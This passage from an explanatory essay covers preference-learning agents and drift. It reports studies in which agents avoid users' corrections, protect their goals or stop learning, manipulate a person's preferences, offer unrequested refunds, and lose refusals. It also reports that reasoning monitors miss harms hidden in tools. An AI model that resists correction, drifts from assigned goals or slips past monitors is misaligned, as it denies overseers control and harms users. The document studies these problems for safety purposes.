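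A counting agent with this design would have to be careful about what it experiences. Suppose its counts are 3 for the goal and 2 for the hole, it can reach either in one step, and it has ten steps left. It always picks the option that scores best. Exploring the hole would take two steps and provide 1 nat of information, which outweighs the 0.81 nats it would lose by its current preferences. An ignorant agent therefore goes in, expecting to return to the goal afterwards. Its counts are then 3 and 4, so it spends the remaining eight steps in the hole, losing another 3.24 nats by its original preferences. A realistic agent foresees this and stays out.

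In the 2016 model, an agent chooses its next utility function separately from its action in the world, so it can keep its goals without giving anything up. When an agent learns its preferences by counting outcomes, each outcome also changes those preferences. To keep them as they are, the agent may therefore have to give up useful information, or anything else it can get only by way of the hole.

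Goal protection helps a designer only if the goals are already right. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a grid where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent walks past. A standard reward maximiser changes its settings so that rocks and diamonds both give reward, and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores the possible correction walks past the user and then collects diamonds, as the designer intended.

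An agent that learns its preferences from flat counts starts with no intended goal to protect. After its first few outcomes it has preferences, mostly by luck, and if it could look ahead, it would have a reason to defend them. Everitt and colleagues warn in the 2016 paper that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. A counting agent would do this by no longer updating its counts.

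### Objections to goal protection

The 2016 theorem assumes a perfect optimiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that small errors in choosing actions can compound, because a slightly worse agent may then modify itself into an even worse one. Suppose each step's value counts for 90% of the previous step's, and an agent can obtain at most 10 in total. If its decisions can fall short of the best by 0.01, the worst-case loss grows exponentially and reaches the full 10 by about step 67. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is off by 0.01 loses at most 0.2, and that loss doesn't grow.

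These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself completely at every step. An agent that can change only one count per step would presumably deteriorate more slowly. But agents that learn preferences by counting usually plan approximately, so foresight wouldn't guarantee that their preferences stayed the same.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate instrumental rationality, which requires it to take the means to its goals. Once the agent has dropped the goal, it no longer has a reason to take the means to it, so there is no moment at which it violates this requirement.

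This challenges the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals. It matters less for predicting what a particular machine will do, because that depends on whether its planner scores a change of goals by its current preferences. Everitt and colleagues proved their result for planners that do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that common learning algorithms break the assumptions behind the argument, and that one of these assumptions is especially likely to fail when an agent learns its reward function.

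*The Veto Variable* (2026) nevertheless applies the results more broadly. It cites both papers by Everitt and colleagues to argue that an agent will treat the people who set and enforce its goals as part of the environment and try to shape them as it would anything else. That conclusion fits hedonistic and realistic agents better than agents like Pepper, whose planners ignore changes in their preferences.

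### Whose preferences should judge the change

Whether a change in preferences is an improvement depends on which preferences you judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for people whose preferences an AI system can influence. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, and he scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. But once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises Bob's total score, using his preferences at the time of each exposure, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

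The same problem arises when an agent changes its own preferences. One example is the agent with counts of 3 for the goal and 1 for the hole, whose attempts to reach the goal succeed 60% of the time. The table shows its total score over ten steps, in nats, from three points of view.

| Preferences used to judge | Always try for the goal | Always enter the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | −7.27 | −13.86 |
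| Those held just before each step | −7.25 | −5.66 |
| Those at the end | −6.28 | −2.41 |

The agent's initial preferences favour the goal, while the other two standards favour the hole. Its final preferences favour the hole most strongly, because using them means evaluating the early falls by a taste the agent acquired only later.

Carroll and colleagues show that judging by the initial preferences also has problems. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Such a system can also make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

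Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it will show people clickbait, because it doesn't account for them losing trust in its recommendations later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these. Each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The most cautious one allows only behaviour that the person would rate at least as highly as inaction under every preference they could come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

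They also point out that the mathematics alone may not determine which standard is right, because a different story with the same counts can make the influence seem welcome. If the hole were a vegetable garden and the goal a sweet shop that was often closed, we might be pleased that the agent had learned to like vegetables.

Three of the eight objectives use inaction as a baseline, but doing nothing also changes the preferences of an agent that learns by counting. An agent that stands still on tile 1 adds to its count for tile 1 at every step.

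## What a designer can do to keep learned preferences on target

A designer can change what a reinforcement learning agent does by changing its reward, but Pepper agents have no reward to change. In the Pepper paper, Sajid and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the designer loses "the only clear communication channel" for setting the agent's goals. They conclude that Pepper wouldn't suit settings where people need control over what the agent does, such as autonomous vehicles. Using it there would require establishing precise preferences under supervision.

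The designer still controls the starting counts, how quickly learned counts fade, which outcomes the agent counts, whose experience it counts and when it stops counting. Each of these can keep preferences closer to the intended ones, but usually reduces some of the flexibility that made learning attractive. Sajid and colleagues started every preference count at 1, so the case for stronger starting counts is based on arithmetic rather than experiments.

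### Starting with a strong preference

Suppose an agent starts with counts of 90 for the goal and 10 for the hole, or Dir(90, 10), so it prefers the goal by nine to one. Each fall adds 1 to the hole's count. After 80 falls in a row the counts are equal and the preference is gone, and one more fall makes the agent prefer the hole. Starting counts of 900 and 100 express the same preference, but erasing it takes 800 falls in a row, because the number of falls needed equals the gap between the counts.

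A single fall can also add several counts. If the agent stays in the hole for twelve time steps and adds each step to a single set of counts, it loses its preference on the seventh fall.

An agent that can choose its outcomes is very unlikely to fall 80 times in a row. If it has two plans, one certain to end at the goal and the other in the hole, a precision γ of 1, and counts of 90 for the goal and 10 for the hole, the chance that it picks the hole 80 times in a row is less than one in 10^40. Its long-run preference for the goal will be close to 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. When agents started with flat counts, feedback turned early luck into lasting preferences. Here the same feedback helps the designer, because the agent mostly produces the outcome it already prefers.

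The agent is more likely to lose the preference when it tries for the goal and fails. If 40% of its attempts succeed and the rest end in the hole, the gap between the goal's count and the hole's shrinks by an average of 0.2 per attempt and closes after about 400 attempts. With a 60% success rate, the agent would keep preferring the goal, but the goal's weight would fall from 90% towards 60%. So strong starting counts work well for easy tasks, but a robot learning a difficult job might eventually prefer the outcomes of its failures.

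Large counts also slow learning that the designer would welcome. If the starting counts are 900 for the goal and 100 for everything else, the goal still has between 82% and 91% of the weight after 100 observations, whatever the agent saw.

*An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* offers some support for informative starting counts, though for learning a model of the world rather than preferences. Agents with flat priors struggle to build coherent models, and instructions or earlier experience might supply better priors. Later observations can correct bad starting counts in a model of the world, but not in preferences.

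### Decay towards the starting counts

Strong starting counts only delay the loss of a preference, while decay can prevent it. The agent keeps its starting counts permanently and stores what it has learned separately, as an excess. At every step, it multiplies the excess by 0.9 and then adds 1 for the outcome it has just observed. An unbroken run of holes produces an excess of 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, approaching a limit of:

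1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The hole's count therefore never passes 20, and the goal keeps at least 90/110, or 81.8%, of the weight. An unbroken run of goals can raise its weight to at most 100/110, or 90.9%. Everything the agent learns has to fit between those two figures. (The Pepper agents that forgot after five episodes had no such protection, because their starting counts were flat.)

The table shows what happens to an agent that starts at Dir(90, 10) and then sees nothing but holes.

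| Share of excess kept at each step | Limit of the excess | Goal's weight in the long run | Holes needed to reverse the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 82% | Never reverses |
| 0.98 | 50 | 60% | Never reverses |
| 0.99 | 100 | 45% | 161 |
| 1 (no decay) | None | 0% | 81 |

The threshold is 0.9875, where the limit of the excess equals the gap of 80 between the starting counts. At or below that value, no amount of experience can reverse the preference.

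That is a problem if the preference ought to change. Suppose the agent's categories are tile 6 and tile 8, and the designer started tile 6 at 90 because the Frisbee was there. If the Frisbee moves permanently to tile 8, the agent will keep preferring tile 6, even if somebody carries the agent to tile 8 every day.

Decay also shortens the agent's memory. When the agent keeps 0.9 of the excess at each step, half of what it has learned disappears in fewer than seven steps, and only half a percent is left after 50. A designer can lengthen the memory by keeping 0.99 of the excess and starting from 900 and 100, which still holds the goal's weight between 82% and 91%. What the agent has learned then takes 69 steps to fall by half, but each observation moves the preference only about a tenth as far.

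The guarantee covers the agent's preferences, not its behaviour. With 0.9 kept, the goal's lead over the hole can shrink to 1.50 nats, so a plan that ended in the hole and offered 2 nats of information would still beat one that ended at the goal and offered none.

### Fixing some preferences and learning the rest

A designer may care a lot about a few outcomes and very little about the others. The designer could then write the agent's preference over scores by hand and let the agent learn a separate preference over positions. The agent would add the two log preferences when it evaluates a plan.

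However, a learned preference can outweigh a fixed one by applying for longer. Suppose the fixed preferences are +4 nats for the goal, 0 for ice and −4 for the hole, and that the agent can climb out of holes. If it goes through a hole instead of over ice, it loses 4 nats once. Suppose also that the hole leads to a tile with a count of 2 and the ice to a tile with a count of 1, because the agent has visited the first tile one more time. The agent then gains 0.69 nats for every step it spends on the first tile instead of the second. Over ten steps, it gains 6.9 nats, which is more than the 4 it loses, so it goes through the hole.

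A designer can limit the learned preferences, perhaps by decay, so that they add up to less than 4 nats over the longest plan. For ten steps on a favourite tile, this means that no tile can be preferred to another by more than about 1.5 to 1. This would be better than giving the hole a preference of zero, which would rule it out completely. On slippery ice, where every plan carries some risk of a fall, every plan would then score minus infinity and the agent couldn't choose between them.

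The designer can also exclude some outcomes from the count. Pepper agents drifted towards neutral ice because there was so much of it, which couldn't have happened if they had counted only goals and holes. But deciding that ice doesn't matter is part of specifying the goal. Sajid and colleagues also found that agents needed a rich set of categories to develop distinct patterns of behaviour. With four reward categories, their agents learned much the same preferences whether or not the lake changed. So a list of categories short enough for a designer to read easily may leave the agent with little to learn.

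A designer could also divide preferences by timescale. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) gives the example of education, where learning often involves suffering now for a later benefit. A tutoring system that learned its preferences from students' moods during each exercise might come to favour easy exercises. Its designer could fix a preference for good results at the end of the course and let the system learn smaller things, such as when to take breaks.

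### Freezing preferences after supervision

Under supervision, the designer would control what the agent experiences while its counts are changing. Starting from counts of 1 and 1, a person could carry the agent to the goal 89 times and to the hole 9 times, then switch off learning. The agent would end up with Dir(90, 10), the same as if the designer had typed in the numbers.

A designer could shape an agent's preferences by repeatedly placing it in front of the desired scene, so that the matching counts rise. This is useful when people can't read the agent's categories, because they can't write down a sensible preference over them either. The 64 unnamed categories that Pepper's neural network forms are an example. If the categories are readable, setting the preferences by hand is faster.

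Once learning stops, nothing the agent does can change its preferences, so the feedback loop is gone. Any mistakes in those preferences also stay until someone supervises the agent again.

Frozen counts can also change in meaning if the neural network keeps training. Category 17, for example, might come to cover different scenes while its count stays the same. Freezing the network as well, as in the Pepper experiments, prevents this but stops the agent from improving its model.

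Other stored experience can still change what the agent does. The simulated mouse with a habit of going left kept going left after the reward moved to the right, although its preferences were fixed. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small experiment with a language model. The agent had an edited description of its own character and memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Restoring the original description, which called for careful reasoning, did not restore the original behaviour while those memories remained. A designer who resets an agent's preference counts may also have to reset its habits and memories.

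### Keeping the original for comparison

A designer can store a copy of the agent's original preferences, which takes almost no memory, and measure risk against it. If those preferences were 90% for the goal and 10% for the hole, a certain fall carries a risk of 2.30 nats, however often the agent has fallen before. Measured against learned preferences, the risk would shrink as the agent kept falling, so it would stop serving as a warning.

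The designer can also track how far the preferences have moved. For an agent that started at Dir(90, 10) with no decay, the divergence of the original distribution from the current one is 0.03 nats after 10 holes, 0.18 after 40 and 0.37 after 80. An alert set at 0.1 nats, for example, would go off well before the preference reversed.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for 25 simulated characters, all played by the same language model. Each character has an initial profile of values and goals that it can't alter and a current profile that it can. The simulation saves the current profiles at fixed intervals, so the record doesn't depend on when a character decides to revise its own. In the three short runs that varied how readily characters reflected on their memories, only five characters changed their profiles in one run, two in another and one in the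 third. Profiles are only self-descriptions, so a character might change its behaviour without changing its profile. Preference counts are more informative about behaviour because the agent plans with them.

### Learning from an expert

Counting outcomes is easier to justify when an expert produced them. If a skilled player ends most episodes at the Frisbee, that is partly because the player prefers to end there.

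Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, used expert records to set preferences in three standard control problems. In CartPole, a moving cart balances a pole; in Acrobot, a two-part arm swings itself upwards; and in MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A common hand-written preference is a bell curve centred on the goal. This is misleading in MountainCar, because the car first has to back away from the goal to build up speed.

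Their method starts by training a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from an expert. The network learns to predict the expert's next observation, o′, from the current one, o, and this prediction becomes the agent's preference distribution. The agent then learns from a reward that it calculates at each step:

reward = ln P(o′ | o) + information term

The first part is high when the agent reaches the place where the expert would probably have gone next. Shin and colleagues show that expected free energy can serve as a negative value function (an estimate of future reward with the sign reversed), so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train the agent.

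In FrozenLake, an expert observes three tiles of ice for every Frisbee it reaches, so an agent that simply counted the expert's outcomes would prefer ice to the Frisbee by three to one. A designer can avoid this by making the agent's preferences depend on its current observation. The agent then learns that tile 6 should follow tile 3.

Shin and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs. In MountainCar, agents with the bell-curve preference learned very little, while those with expert preferences learned the task. In CartPole, expert preferences led to faster learning. The information term made no significant difference, although CartPole agents without it learned faster at first.

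Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ways of learning from experts. It did better in MountainCar and CartPole than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as their method in MountainCar and better in CartPole, without any practice in the environment. So expert preferences worked better than a crude hand-written preference, but the experiments don't show an advantage over copying the expert directly. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the environments were simple and the learning process unstable.

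A fixed set of demonstrations breaks the feedback loop because the agent's actions can't add to the set. An agent that falls into a hole a thousand times still has the same preferences afterward, so this kind of learning is uninfluenceable once the demonstrations are in place. The loop would return if the designer mixed the agent's own episodes into the expert's demonstrations or let the agent choose which demonstrations to see.

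However, the agent inherits the expert's mistakes. Suppose an expert reaches the Frisbee in 95 of 100 episodes and slips into the hole in the other five. An agent that counted these final outcomes, starting from a count of 1 for each, would give the hole 6% of its preference, because the record doesn't mark the slips as accidents. It would also have no guidance in places the expert never visited.

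An agent that learns its preferences from an expert also inherits the expert's goals. Shin and colleagues took their experts from a public collection of reinforcement learning agents, which other people had trained on reward functions. The preferences in the experiment therefore came indirectly from those reward functions, and any flaws in them could have passed to the new agents.

Language models can similarly pick up goals from a poor example. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested them as agents in a simulated stock market and found that newer models consistently kept to their assigned goal in the original test, but often drifted from it when their input included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

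### Writing preferences by hand

A designer who can describe the goal may not need preference learning. But according to Mazzaglia and colleagues, defining an artificial agent's preferences is still an unsolved problem for many practical applications. When a designer can define them, their form makes a large difference. Torresan and colleagues found this on a three-by-three grid when they compared four ways of writing the same goal, with ten agents for each and 200 episodes of five steps.

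A hard goal puts nearly all of the preference on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it over several, with more on those closer to the target. The designer can set either kind of goal for the final tile alone or add intermediate goals, so that the preferred tile moves along a route during the episode.

| | With intermediate steps | Final tile only |
|---|---|---|
| Hard goal | Every agent succeeded in every episode from episode 8 | Success fell sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
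| Soft goal | The main learning phase ended by episode 17, but some agents failed in later episodes | Much the same as for hard goals, with slightly more successes overall |

Agents whose only goal was a final tile were on it 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard goals. They could reach it only at the last of the five steps, so they succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes, respectively.

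Soft goals with intermediate steps were less reliable because no plan could satisfy them. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so an agent is on exactly one tile at each step and can't match a preference spread over several. All the plans had divergences between 2 and 4 nats, and those that reached the goal weren't clearly different from those that didn't. With hard goals, the plan that followed the route was easy to distinguish from the others.

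The agents with hard goals and intermediate steps gave up exploration for this reliability, since they settled on one of the six successful plans and repeated it. The designer also had to know a good route in advance, which often isn't feasible in more complex environments.

Torresan and colleagues kept preferences fixed and left Dirichlet learning for future work, so their results don't show whether an agent that starts with a well-written preference would keep it while learning by counting.

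### Drift in agents that learn after deployment

Some agents built on language models keep changing after deployment by rewriting their own instructions, memories and tools, while the underlying model's weights stay the same. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled measurement of the resulting drift. The study gave personal-assistant agents ordinary tasks with feedback, let them update themselves, and then tested them on later tasks alongside matching agents that had never updated.

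The updated agents behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the frozen agents. In 514 cases only the updated agent behaved unsafely, and in 242 only the frozen one did. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only on request rather than by default.

An automated search rewrote the tasks behind these figures to find ones where the updated agent failed and the frozen one didn't. The figures therefore don't describe everyday use, and the search probably widened the gap between the two agents. The paper also reports 316 failures in 720 tests for updated agents and none for frozen ones. But the search had selected those tests for this same pattern, so the zero is not evidence that frozen agents are safe.

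The assistants' drift is closer to the problem of a badly specified reward, because they changed in response to feedback about whether they had completed their tasks, and some of the lessons they wrote down were too broad. A counting agent can come to prefer the hole just because it has often been in it, even if nobody approved.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the example of a customer service agent that learns to link refunds with good feedback and starts offering refunds nobody has asked for. They also tested a coding agent, which refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it built up a memory of strategies from ordinary programming tasks and 54.4% afterwards.

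The closest parallel to experience weakening a strong starting preference is an experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small language model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it five rounds of easy problems that it could usually solve without the tool. Using the tool carried a larger penalty, and a record of past choices and rewards stayed in the model's input. On hard problems, its tool use fell from 57% to 17% and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. Without the tool training, the same model's accuracy fell only from 55% to 50%, so the trained model ended up less accurate. Neither the preference nor its decline involved counting outcomes, since training produced the preference and rewards weakened it.

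Das and colleagues also tested a safeguard that checks an agent's written reasoning for unresolved risks before the agent responds. With one of their models, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs from agents that had revised their instructions or memories, but only 55% from agents that had revised their tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool it is about to use will leak private data.
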